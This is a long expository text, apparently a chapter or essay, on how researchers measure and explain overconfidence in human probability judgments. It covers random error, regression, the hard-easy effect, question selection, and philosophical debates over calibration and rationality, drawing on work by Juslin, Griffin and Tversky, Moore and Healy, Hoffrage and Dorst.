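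Luck of this size is common. On a test of 50 questions, a person whose long-run hit rate is 75% will typically score about 6 percentage points above or below that. Mean confidence varies less because each answer contributes a value between 50% and 100%, while each answer counts as either 0% or 100% in the hit rate. The random selection of questions adds further variation, as it did in the tests drawn from the 100 city pairs.

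### Regression toward the mean

When two measurements are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. For instance, students with the highest marks on one exam usually do somewhat worse on the next, because luck raised some of their marks on the first. Stated confidence and accuracy are also imperfectly related.

This effect does not depend on the ends of the scale. Suppose a person gives 200 answers, of which 50 deserve 60% confidence, 100 deserve 70% and 50 deserve 80%. Each report is again 10 points too high or too low, with equal chance, so the reports run from 50% to 90% and none has to be cut off.

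| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Where they come from | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Answers that deserve 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 50 | Answers that deserve 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 50 | Half deserve 60%, half deserve 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 50 | Answers that deserve 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 25 | Answers that deserve 80% | 80% |

The person looks overconfident at 80% and 90% and underconfident at 50% and 60% because random error raised a disproportionate share of the high reports and lowered a disproportionate share of the low ones. If a researcher sorts the same answers by true probability, both patterns disappear, because answers with a true probability of 80% get reports of 70% and 90%, which average 80%. That method shows underconfidence only if errors pull reports toward the middle, as they do near the end of a scale.

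Regression can also create a hard-easy effect between subjects or between people. If a group's long-run hit rates on four subjects are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and its mean confidence is 70%, 70%, 80% and 80%, its scores are +10, 0, 0 and −10. Confidence follows accuracy, but not perfectly. The pattern isn't due to luck, so it would remain if the group answered thousands more questions.

Juslin and colleagues regard this lasting kind of regression as more genuine than the effects of measurement error, but they doubt that it reflects a bias in how people think. A popular explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memory mainly for evidence that supports their chosen answer. For this to explain the whole hard-easy effect, people would have to switch to searching for contrary evidence whenever the hit rate rose above 75%. This is a good argument against the idea that a single bias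 toward one's own answers causes the whole pattern. But people may still be poor at noticing how difficult a subject is, which would be a real limitation of their judgment without being a bias toward their own answers.

A hard-easy effect appears whenever mean confidence rises by less than the hit rate between a hard test and an easy one. To avoid it, a person would have to raise mean confidence by as much as the hit rate rises, which requires a nearly perfect sense of difficulty. In *The Disutility of the Hard-Easy Effect in Choice Confidence* (2009), Merkle worked out the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Observing the effect is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of it. The size of the effect that remains after correction is more informative, and it was small in Juslin and colleagues'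 own data.

### Moore and Healy's model of estimated test scores

People can also produce a hard-easy effect by handling uncertainty sensibly. Moore and Healy developed a model of how students estimate their total score on a quiz they have just taken. A student begins with an expectation based on earlier quizzes, then gets a rough feeling for how this one went. Because she knows the feeling may be wrong, she chooses an estimate between the two. Her estimate will therefore tend to be too low if the quiz was easier than she expected and too high if it was harder.

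In the model, a student's score *X* is the sum of *S*, the average score on the quiz, and *L*, the luck or skill that sets her apart from other students. Before the quiz she expects a score of *m*, but she is uncertain about both *S* and *L*, with variances *v*<sub>S</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub>. Afterwards she has a feeling *y* about her score, equal to *X* plus an error with mean zero and variance *v*<sub>E</sub>.

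If all these quantities are independent and follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule tells her how far to move from *m* toward *y*. The fraction is the covariance of her score and her feeling, divided by the variance of the feeling. Her score and her feeling differ only by the error, so their covariance is *v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub>, while the variance of the feeling is *v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>. The rest of the weight stays on her original expectation:

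expected own score = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*y*, where *w* = *v*<sub>E</sub> / (*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>).

The weight on the prior expectation, *w*, is thus the error variance divided by the total variance. If her feeling contains no error, *w* is zero and she relies entirely on the feeling.

She can use the same feeling to estimate how another student did, but it is less informative. The two students share only the difficulty of the quiz, so the covariance between her feeling and the other student's score is *v*<sub>S</sub>, and the weight on the prior expectation rises to (*v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>) / (*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>).

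Moore and Healy print this larger weight in their formula for a student's own score, apparently by mistake. It would leave some weight on the prior expectation even when *v*<sub>E</sub> is zero, but they write that a student who observes her score without error should believe exactly what she observes. Healy and Moore's companion paper, *Bayesian Overconfidence*, gives the two weights derived here. The larger weight does not change the direction of any prediction, because both weights lie between zero and one.

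Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4 for the quiz, 2 for luck or skill and 2 for error. She gives her expectation a weight of 0.25 when estimating her own score and 0.5 when estimating another student's. If she scores 9 on an easy quiz and her feeling about her score is accurate, she will estimate 8 for herself and 7 for the other student. She therefore underestimates her own score but thinks she beat the other student. If she scores 1 on a hard quiz and her feeling is again accurate, she will estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the other student, so she overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than the other student.

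To test these predictions, Moore and Healy gave 82 people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after the quiz, before seeing the answers. A proper scoring rule determined part of their pay, so they had a reason to state their real beliefs.

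Before the quizzes, participants expected an average of 5.36 correct answers for themselves and the same for the other person. Their averages afterwards were as follows, with the estimates for the other person taken from Healy and Moore's account of the same experiment:

| Quizzes | Actual own score | Estimated own score | Estimated score of the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
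| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The results on the easy and hard quizzes matched the model's predictions. Participants underestimated their own scores on the easy quizzes by 0.22 and overestimated them on the hard ones by 0.79, and their estimates of the other person's scores were further off in the same directions. Those who were least sure of their own scores, as measured by the width of the range they considered likely, made the largest errors of both kinds. This also fits the model, because people with a less reliable feeling about their score should rely more on their prior expectations. Practice did not remove the errors, even though participants saw their actual scores after every quiz.

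The fit is less good in detail, because no single weight describes both the easy and the hard quizzes. Participants' estimates moved about 94% of the way from their original expectation to their actual score on the easy quizzes, but only about 83% of the way on the hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about easy quizzes. Most people know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, but they are less likely to know whether they are right about the best-selling album of all time.

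The ends of the scale may also have contributed. The most common score was 10 on the easy quizzes and 0 on the hard ones, and someone who scored 0 can err only by guessing too high. Healy and Moore think this explains only part of the result, because Moore had found similar patterns in another study where scores had no upper or lower limit. They acknowledge that the experiment does not show that people follow Bayes's rule, because any process that leaves estimates between the original expectation and the actual score would produce much the same results.

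The model does not explain overprecision, which also appeared in the experiment. Participants gave about 90% probability to ranges that contained the actual score only 73% of the time. The rate was 55% for predictions made before the quiz and about 85% for those made after it.

Students in this model discount their feelings, whereas the noisy judge in the earlier examples reports every error in full. A student who discounts by the right amount is well calibrated when a researcher sorts the results by her estimates, so when she expects 8, she averages 8. She looks biased only when the researcher sorts by actual scores, which she did not know when she made her estimates. A hard-easy effect in estimated totals is therefore compatible with rational judgment.

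### Whether any overconfidence is left

Noise can produce apparent overconfidence, but it may not explain all the overconfidence that researchers have observed. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method that compares real answers with those expected from a person whose true judgments are perfectly calibrated but whose reports contain random error. In the first example above, reports of 100% were right 95% of the time because of noise alone. If a real person with the same amount of noise were right only 80% of the time when reporting 100%, noise would explain 5 points of the 20-point gap.

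When Budescu and colleagues applied their method to a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond what the baseline predicted. This is good evidence that random error did not explain all of the overconfidence in their data. The rest did not necessarily come from a bias in thinking, because a test with too many questions where usually good cues point to the wrong answer would also produce overconfidence that noise can't explain. Juslin and colleagues list this study among several that found overconfidence with difficult questions.

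Other critics questioned the idea of splitting overconfidence into a real part and an artificial one. Harvey (1997) objected that people who called overconfidence a regression effect seemed to be using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Brenner (2000) criticized Erev and colleagues directly in *Should Observed Overconfidence Be Dismissed as a Statistical Artifact?* The dispute about random error continued for years. Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) wrote *The Role of Random Error in Confidence Judgment* in reply to another critique, by Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt.

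Nobody can observe the true judgments in the error models. Researchers infer them from reports, and the result depends on what they assume about the errors. Suppose a person answering questions of the same kind reports 80% confidence half of the time and 99% the other half, and is right 92% of the time. If errors cancel on the probability scale, the person's true judgment is the average, 89.5%, and the person is slightly underconfident. But some models assume that errors cancel on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The average on that scale corresponds to a probability of about 95%, which makes the same person slightly overconfident.

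If an expert's claims of certainty are right only 95% of the time, treating them as certain is a mistake whether the cause is random error or bias. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. Averaging one person's judgments of the same question, made at different times, removes much of the random error. But Ariely and colleagues point out that the average need not be better calibrated than the single judgments, because any systematic tendency to state probabilities too high or too low remains.

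## Whether selection or difficulty explains the data

In the 1991 experiments, students were well calibrated on average on randomly drawn questions about cities, but the same students were overconfident on selected general-knowledge questions. The city questions were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect might explain the result regardless of how the researchers chose the questions.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky raised this objection a year later in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state had more inhabitants, a higher voting rate and a higher level of education. People answered correctly 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, report that people were overconfident on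 all three topics, and more so on the harder ones. On the population questions, mean confidence was 75%, which was 7 percentage points above accuracy.

Random sampling had therefore not removed overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky argued that the contrast between the two sets in the 1991 study "could be entirely due to the difficulty effect".

The rival explanations differ most clearly on hard random sets. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that the hard-easy effect would disappear if researchers drew both the hard and the easy questions at random from classes people knew well, and that it would reverse if the harder set was random and the easier set contained too many exceptions. If only difficulty matters, a hard random set should produce as much overconfidence as an equally hard selected set.

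### The strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky proposed that difficulty matters because people pay attention mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much evidence there is or how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight, and people who rely on it will be overconfident. They will be underconfident when a large body of evidence points only moderately in one direction.

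An earlier version of their paper, which Tversky (1990) included in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force, describes a test of this idea. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw 12 sets of results, all with more heads than tails, and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives the odds in favour of heads as

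(0.6 / 0.4)<sup>*h* − *t*</sup>,

where *h* is the number of heads and *t* the number of tails. Only the difference between the two counts. In each of these four sets there were five more heads than tails, so the correct probability was the same:

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

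The students were slightly overconfident after five heads in five spins and very underconfident after 33 spins. In the manuscript's analysis, the proportion of heads influenced their answers about six times as much as the number of spins did, while Bayes's rule gives the two equal influence. Random error in reporting can't explain this pattern, because errors that depend only on the true probability would have affected all four rows equally.

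Tversky (1992), in a later report with the same title, wrote that the theory could also explain why overconfidence rises as questions get harder. Someone might have a strong impression that a state is well educated because it has famous universities, though these are weak evidence about the average resident. On a hard topic, many strong impressions would rest on similarly weak evidence, and people would not lower their confidence enough.

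The theory is hard to apply to a quiz. Strength and weight have exact values for a series of coin spins, but a researcher usually has to infer them for a general-knowledge question, and may be tempted to infer low weight from the overconfidence itself.

Another experiment in the manuscript avoids part of this problem by comparing topics on which people plainly have different amounts of evidence. Students who had never met interviewed each other for five minutes, then played a game in which each could cooperate or try to take advantage of the other. Before playing, they predicted their own choices under 10 sets of payoffs and the other student's choices under 10 more. Their confidence was 84% for themselves and 83% for the other student, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% about the other student. Trick questions are an unlikely explanation, since the payoffs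 for both kinds of prediction came from the same 20 sets. The students seem to have hardly allowed for how little they could learn about a stranger in five minutes.

### Random question sets sorted by difficulty

Brenner and colleagues, including Tversky, extended the argument to 25 data sets that Juslin and two co-authors had compiled, all using randomly drawn questions. People were well calibrated on average. But they were overconfident in all five data sets with hit rates of 65% or less, by an average of 7 percentage points, and underconfident in all four with hit rates above 78%, by an average of 5 points. Brenner and colleagues knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced overconfidence by more than the difference in difficulty would predict.

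These data contradict the prediction that random sampling eliminates the hard-easy effect. They are much weaker evidence that difficulty causes overconfidence, because Brenner and colleagues sorted the sets by observed hit rate, which is also part of the overconfidence score. The researchers acknowledged in the same article that sorting this way should by itself make overconfidence fall as accuracy rises.

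Merkle later showed that this statistical effect is hard to avoid. Random errors in a well-calibrated person's reports could remove it only if they were very large. If the correct confidence levels are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the error variance would have to reach about 0.167, or a typical error of 41 percentage points. Estimates of this variance from real data range from 0.015 to 0.03, or typical errors of 12 to 17 points.

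When many people take the same test, luck with individual answers largely averages out, but luck in the drawing of questions does not, because everyone gets the same questions. If a random set happens to contain many exceptions, the test will look hard and the people taking it will look overconfident, however many of them there are.

Brenner and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 206 Stanford students rated their personalities and answered 78 questions about their habits, preferences and choice of occupation. Another 39 students received a short profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted the answers, such as whether someone with that profile enjoyed gambling. Their mean confidence was 72.1%, and they were right 59.6% of the time.

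Half of the 39 predicted the answers of one randomly chosen person, and the other half estimated what percentage of people with the profile gave each answer. The two groups were overconfident to almost the same extent, which is good evidence that asking for a frequency does not always eliminate overconfidence. The result is less informative about selection, because the researchers chose their questions to cover a wide range of activities and did not draw them at random from a defined class.

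### Why matching questions by hit rate does not settle the matter

Gigerenzer and colleagues had anticipated the criticism that people might simply be well calibrated about cities. They calculated how many students had answered each of the 50 general-knowledge questions correctly, then picked 50 city questions with the same hit rates. The calibration curves for the two sets were nearly identical, and both showed clear overconfidence. They concluded that the subject made no difference and that selected questions produce overconfidence about cities just as they do about other things.

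The comparison suggests that there is nothing special about cities. But it can't separate selection from difficulty, because the two sets were equally difficult and produced equal overconfidence, which is what Griffin and Tversky would also have predicted.

Picking questions by their observed hit rate also produces overconfidence under almost any theory. Suppose students answer 100 questions about cities with an average confidence of 70% on every question. They get 90% right on half of the questions and 50% right on the other half, so their overconfidence score for the whole set is zero. A researcher who picks only the 50 questions with the low hit rate will find a score of +20.

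The 50 questions could have a low hit rate because a usually reliable cue fails on them, because people do not notice that they are hard, or because the students who took part happened to know little about those cities. The score is +20 in each case. It would stay at zero only if confidence had fallen from 70% to 50% on the questions people tended to get wrong. A better test is to choose hard questions without looking at the answers, for example by picking a harder topic and drawing questions from it at random.

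### A review of 130 question sets

By 1998 there were enough studies to compare the explanations across many question sets at once. In the review they published in 2000, Juslin and colleagues collected every data set they could find in which people without professional expertise had answered general-knowledge questions in the half-range format. They left out studies in which an experimental treatment, such as training against overconfidence, had changed the results. They classed a set as representative only if its researchers stated that they had defined a population and drawn from it at random. All other sets counted as selected, including those whose researchers had not explained their choice of questions. The averages were as follows:

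| | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Hit rate | 64% | 72% |
| Over/underconfidence score | +9 | +1 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 | 3 |

The selection theory predicts the equal confidence, since a surplus of exceptions lowers the hit rate but not people's confidence. The last row shows that most representative sets had small scores of either sign, so their near-zero overall score is not just the result of large errors cancelling out.

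This comparison still mixes selection with difficulty, because the selected sets were harder on average. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared the 12 representative sets that had hit rates below 70% with the 29 selected sets whose hit rates matched theirs to two decimal places. Both groups had an average hit rate of 65%. The average score was +10 for the selected sets and +5 for the representative ones, each with a margin of error of 2 points.

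Since the hit rates were equal, these scores imply a mean confidence of about 75% on the selected sets and 70% on the representative ones. This difference makes sense if people have no good cue for most questions in a hard representative set, while a hard selected set contains more questions on which a good cue misleads them. Difficulty alone would not produce the difference, so the review supplied the evidence that Brenner and colleagues had said was missing.

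Matching whole studies by hit rate raises a milder version of the problem with the 50 city questions. A representative set with a low hit rate may have been included partly because of bad luck, which would make its score too high. A selected set that matched it may have had good luck, which would make its score too low. Both errors would shrink the gap between the two groups, so they can't explain it.

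A more serious limitation is that the studies differed in many ways besides their choice of questions. About half of the representative sets (17 of 35) came from the reviewers' own laboratory in Uppsala, while many of the selected sets came from the United States. Juslin and colleagues found a significant difference between selected and representative sets both among Swedish participants and among the others, so nationality is an unlikely explanation. They still advised caution about drawing causal conclusions from such varied studies.

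Juslin and colleagues found no representative set with both a hit rate above 75% and significant overconfidence. They argued that a general bias toward overconfidence should appear at most levels of difficulty, and that researchers can't prove such a bias using only hard questions, just as they can't prove a bias toward underconfidence using only very easy ones. This is a strong argument against a general bias, but it does not count in the same way against Griffin and Tversky's theory, which also predicts underconfidence when people have plenty of evidence.

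### What remains of the hard-easy effect

Griffin and Tversky's theory can explain a hard-easy effect in quizzes only if the effect is real. The review's data show an apparent effect in both selected and representative question sets. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the hit rate, the score fell by 7.2 points in the selected sets and 5.3 points in the representative ones (slopes of −0.72 and −0.53).

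Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove two of the statistical causes described earlier, the ends of the confidence scale and the use of the hit rate on both axes. They corrected only the 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, because they didn't have the original answers for the others. To correct for the ends of the scale, they estimated the slope that random reporting errors alone would produce (−0.22) and subtracted it from the observed slope.

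For the other problem they used the split-half method that Klayman, Soll and colleagues introduced in *Overconfidence* (1999), and then swapped the two halves of each set and repeated the calculation. The results for the 17 sets were:

| Correction | Slope | Variation in scores that the hit rate accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | 51% |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 | 31% |
| Hit rate on both axes | −0.42 | 23% |
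| Both | −0.20 | 6% |

With both corrections, the expected score was +3 for a set with a 50% hit rate and −6 for one with a 100% hit rate, and the remaining slope was no longer statistically significant. Juslin and colleagues warned that each correction relies on assumptions that are hard to check, and that errors may accumulate when the corrections are combined.

The final estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the true slope could be anywhere from about −0.47, a substantial hard-easy effect, to slightly above zero. The data fit the view that most of the effect is statistical, but they do not prove that all of it is. Juslin and colleagues wrote that their results, if correct, refuted the strength-and-weight theory. That seems too strong, because the coin experiment does not depend on the hard-easy effect in quizzes. However, the results do make the theory much less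 necessary for explaining that effect.

Plotting the scores against mean confidence instead of the hit rate gives a simpler picture, because luck affects mean confidence much less. When Juslin and colleagues did this for all 130 sets, neither the representative sets nor the selected sets had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Scores for the representative sets were scattered around zero at every level of confidence, and scores for the selected sets were scattered around a higher value.

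Klayman and colleagues had used their method on two-choice questions about eight topics. After the correction, they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect. Overconfidence varied from topic to topic, but it was not consistently greater on the harder topics, so neither a general bias nor difficulty explains these differences. People may judge how well their cues work more accurately for some topics than for others.

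### Hard and easy questions drawn in the same way

The most direct test is to draw two sets of questions at random in the same way, with one expected to be hard and the other easy. Hoffrage tried this around the time of the 1991 study. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011), which describes the results in full, reports that the first attempt failed because a prediction about the questions was wrong.

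Hoffrage asked 56 people, mainly students at the University of Konstanz, to compare the populations of 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of American ones. To make the sets comparable, he gave each pair the same two population ranks in both countries. If one question compared the 10th and 40th largest German cities, for instance, another compared the 10th and 40th largest American cities. He and his colleagues expected the participants to do much better on their own country. The results were:

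| Cities | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79.5% | 75.7% | +3.8 |
| American | 72.3% | 76.0% | −3.7 |

Because the hit rates were almost equal, the experiment could not show whether difficulty matters when the sampling is the same. But the scores still differed by 7.5 points, and 48 of the 56 participants had a higher score for the German cities. Neither difficulty nor selection can account for that difference, because the two sets had the same difficulty and came from the same sampling procedure.

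Anton Kühberger, a colleague of Hoffrage's, suggested why the participants had done so well on the American cities. They had never heard of many of these cities, so they could often just pick the one they recognized, a strategy that became known as the recognition heuristic. They seem not to have realized how much their ignorance helped them, so they were underconfident about the American cities. They knew many more facts about German cities, and these facts raised their confidence without making them any more accurate.

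Hoffrage's second attempt produced a hard set and an easy set. He took pairs from a list of 286 famous people and asked 100 students in Salzburg either who was born earlier or who lived longer. It is fairly easy to tell that Plato was born before Einstein, but much harder to tell who lived longer.

| Question | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born earlier | 76.8% | 73.5% | +3.3 |
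| Lived longer | 62.3% | 57.1% | +5.2 |

The hit rate was 16.4 points lower for the harder question and mean confidence was 14.5 points lower, so overconfidence rose by only 1.9 points. The students therefore noticed most of the difference in difficulty. Reporting errors of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated in Uppsala would alone have raised overconfidence by about 3.6 points, which leaves nothing for a separate effect of difficulty to explain. This is the best evidence here against Griffin and Tversky's objection, because Hoffrage made the questions hard by changing the topic, not by selecting questions that people had answered badly.

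However, the students were slightly overconfident on both sets, while the selection theory predicts a score of zero on each. In Hoffrage's third experiment, Austrian students became overconfident when the random pairs came only from the largest American cities. The estimates they made after answering help explain why. Asked how often a better-known city is larger than a lesser-known one, they gave higher estimates for the largest cities, where the cue was less reliable. They had not learned how a cue's reliability changes with the reference class, and random sampling can't correct a mistaken belief about a cue.

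### How much selection explains

The matched sets in the review can be used to divide the overconfidence on hard quizzes roughly by cause. At a hit rate of 65%, the average overconfidence score on selected sets was +10. The score is half as large on representative sets, so selection accounts for about 5 points. Reporting errors of the size estimated in Uppsala would produce another 2 or 3 points at that hit rate. The remaining 2 or 3 points are hardly larger than the margin of error, and chance may explain some of them, since Juslin and colleagues picked out the representative sets with low hit rates, some of which may have drawn unusually hard questions.

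This division applies to averages over many studies, and some individual results do not fit it. Griffin and Tversky's questions about the populations of US states produced a score of +7 at a hit rate of 68%, and reporting errors would explain only about 2 of those points. Brenner and colleagues also cite a 1995 conference paper by Ariely, Zauberman and Wallsten, who found overconfidence on randomly selected questions after ruling out statistical causes. We should expect such results if people judge their cues well for some topics and badly for others, as experiments by Klayman and colleagues and by Hoffrage suggest.

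Selection is also a less convincing explanation when nobody writes the questions. Brenner and colleagues point to overconfidence among doctors judging whether patients had pneumonia, economists forecasting recessions and amateur bridge players predicting whether they would make their contracts. In these cases the questions came from the patients who arrived, the state of the economy and the cards. Juslin and colleagues limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and accepted that biases in how people search for evidence or think about themselves might cause overconfidence in other tasks.

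## What poor calibration shows about rationality

The choice of questions and random error may explain why people's confidence fails to match their accuracy, but not whether people are at fault for the mismatch. Suppose someone gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and only 30 of them, or 60%, are right. Anyone with the answer key can confirm the mismatch, but whether the person should have been less confident depends on what they knew at the time. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She gets many answers wrong because she is misinformed, not because she is irrational.

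Psychologists often use "overconfidence" both for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy and for a fault in reasoning. Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, knew of no calibration study that separately investigated how confident people ought to be.

### The dispute over single events

Psychologists argued in the 1990s about whether poor calibration shows irrationality. In his 1991 article on cognitive illusions, Gigerenzer claimed that a gap between people's confidence in single answers and the proportion they get right in the long run breaks no law of probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so for them a single event has no probability. The frequentist mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that probability theory had nothing to do with whether Germany would one day be at war with Liberia. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees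 of belief and require only that a person's beliefs be consistent. The subjectivist Bruno de Finetti held that no experience could prove someone's probability for a particular event right or wrong.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research had traced many errors of judgment to mental shortcuts, replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They imagined a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident that he will recover completely, but who is right only 75% of the time when she says this. The patient would have good reason to be upset, and they thought the surgeon would also see the mismatch as a failure. They believed that people's probabilities should be calibrated and that Gigerenzer seemed unwilling to judge them by any standard.

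In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that Kahneman and Tversky were free to hold their view of probability, but he objected to their using it as a standard of sound reasoning for all experimental participants.

The philosopher Peter Vranas then tried to clear up the dispute in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000). He pointed out that calibration research compares a frequency with a level of confidence that a person has stated many times, not with confidence in one event. If someone gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, something is wrong with those probabilities. De Finetti's remark about particular events is no defence, because those probabilities implied that about 7,000 of the claims would be true.

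Vranas also reported that Gigerenzer did not deny that standards for single-event judgments exist. Vranas conceded that the surgeon's case differs from a quiz, so it does not directly show that overconfidence on a quiz is an error. Gigerenzer (2001), in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, stressed this difference. He argued that researchers cannot demand perfect calibration regardless of how they chose the questions, because a test full of exceptions to good cues will mislead people who use them. He also accused psychologists of a double standard because they fault people who don't expect extreme results to regress toward the mean, but had faulted people for miscalibration that regression can produce.

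These exchanges narrowed the dispute. Frequencies can count against a large set of beliefs, but only under certain conditions, which the participants had not worked out.

### Why independence matters

The example of the 10,000 claims depends on the claims being independent. Dorst illustrates this with an urn of 100 misprinted coins, 60 with heads on both sides and 40 with tails on both sides. Someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. For each toss, the right confidence in heads is 60%. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so a person who predicts heads every time will be right about all of them or none.

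The person's over/underconfidence score will therefore be either −40 or +60, even though they have made no mistake. Over many draws the scores would average zero, since 60% of the coins have two heads. But tossing one of these coins ten times reveals no more about the person's judgment than tossing it once.

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered people who have consistent probabilities but don't learn the outcomes as they go, as is usual in a quiz. When the order of the events makes no difference, such people can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein wrote that earlier research had not tested this condition, though they suspected that the widespread findings of overconfidence were still valid.

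A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that any forecaster in this position whose probabilities are consistent must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory, because no realistic forecaster is so sure. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, had argued that people who are unsure of their own calibration will not regard any two events as independent, because an error about one is a reason to doubt their judgment about the other.

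### When miscalibration is evidence of irrationality

These results concern what people should expect of their own answers, but a researcher has to decide what to expect of someone else's. Dorst considers all the answers that a person gives with 80% confidence and compares the proportion that are right with the rational confidence, meaning the confidence the person's evidence supports. The researcher can observe only the proportion, and so needs to know when it is a good guide to the rational confidence.

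Dorst's argument starts from a condition called deference. If the researcher somehow learned that the rational confidence in these answers averaged *x*, the researcher should also have confidence *x* in each of them. In symbols,

*P*(answer is right | *R* = *x*) = *x*,

where *R* is the average rational confidence. This is reasonable if the person knows everything the researcher knows about the test and also knows which questions these answers belong to.

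The argument also requires independence. Once the researcher knows *R*, learning whether some answers are right should not change the researcher's confidence in the others. The urn example satisfies deference but violates independence, because one toss reveals how all the others will land.

When both conditions hold, the proportion of correct answers will probably be close to *R*. Suppose a person gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, and the researcher initially considers the rational confidence equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. The chance that it is below 75%, which would make the person substantially too confident, is 37.5%. If only 35 of the 50 answers are right, this chance rises to 78%, so poor calibration is good evidence of irrationality in this case.

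The inference can fail once the researcher also learns the hit rate for the whole test. Dorst argues that the hit rate alone is weak evidence of whether the person's confidence was rational. People who exaggerate their confidence still tend to choose the answer their evidence favours, so they get about as many right as a rational person with the same evidence would.

But a surprisingly low hit rate does suggest that the person had misleading evidence or bad luck, which they could not have known when they answered. The researcher should then expect fewer than 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence to be right, even if 80% was the rational confidence. If the hit rate is zero, none of them can be right.

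Suppose the low hit rate reduces the researcher's expectations by 10 percentage points, so that answers deserving 80% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. A rational person would then be expected to get 35 of the 50 right. The chance that the person was substantially too confident falls from 37.5% to 22%, instead of rising to 78%.

This argument applies only when the hit rate is lower than a rational person would have expected. If people could have seen that a topic was hard, they should have lowered their confidence. The argument therefore does not refute Griffin and Tversky's claim that people fail to notice when their evidence is weak.

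### A simulated judge who makes no mistakes

To estimate how much miscalibration to expect from rational people, Dorst simulated a judge who can tell the exact bias of every coin. The coins' chances of landing heads range from 50% to 100%. The judge always predicts heads and gives the coin's bias as her confidence. Dorst ran many such tests and grouped them by hit rate:

| Hit rate | Mean confidence | Over/underconfidence score |
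|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.7% | +12.7 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 77% | −13 |

A short calculation gives the same figures. If biases of 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% are equally common, the judge's mean confidence is 78.9% on the tosses she gets right and 63.3% on those she gets wrong. On a test with a 60% hit rate, her mean confidence is therefore 0.6 × 78.9% + 0.4 × 63.3% = 72.7%.

Tests with low hit rates contain slightly more coins with weak biases, and the judge lowers her confidence for those coins. But most of the shortfall in hits is bad luck, so she shows a strong hard-easy effect even though all her probabilities are correct.

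Luck of this kind matters mainly on short tests. About one in ten tests with 20 coins has a hit rate of 60% or lower, but almost no tests with 200 coins do. A low hit rate on a long test needs another explanation, such as misleading evidence that affects many answers at once.

### Dorst's study of American cities

Dorst then compared the simulations with real answers. He recruited 200 US residents online, excluded one who failed an attention check, and asked each of the others to compare the populations of 20 pairs of cities, drawn at random from the 190 possible pairs of the 20 largest US cities. He classed a question as easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were correct and as hard if fewer were.

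| Questions | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |

Sorting the questions by hit rate exaggerates the contrast between hard and easy questions, but it can't explain the overall score of +11.8, which includes every question. An unlucky draw of questions is also a poor explanation, because the participants gave nearly 4,000 answers to only 190 questions, enough to cover almost the whole reference class many times.

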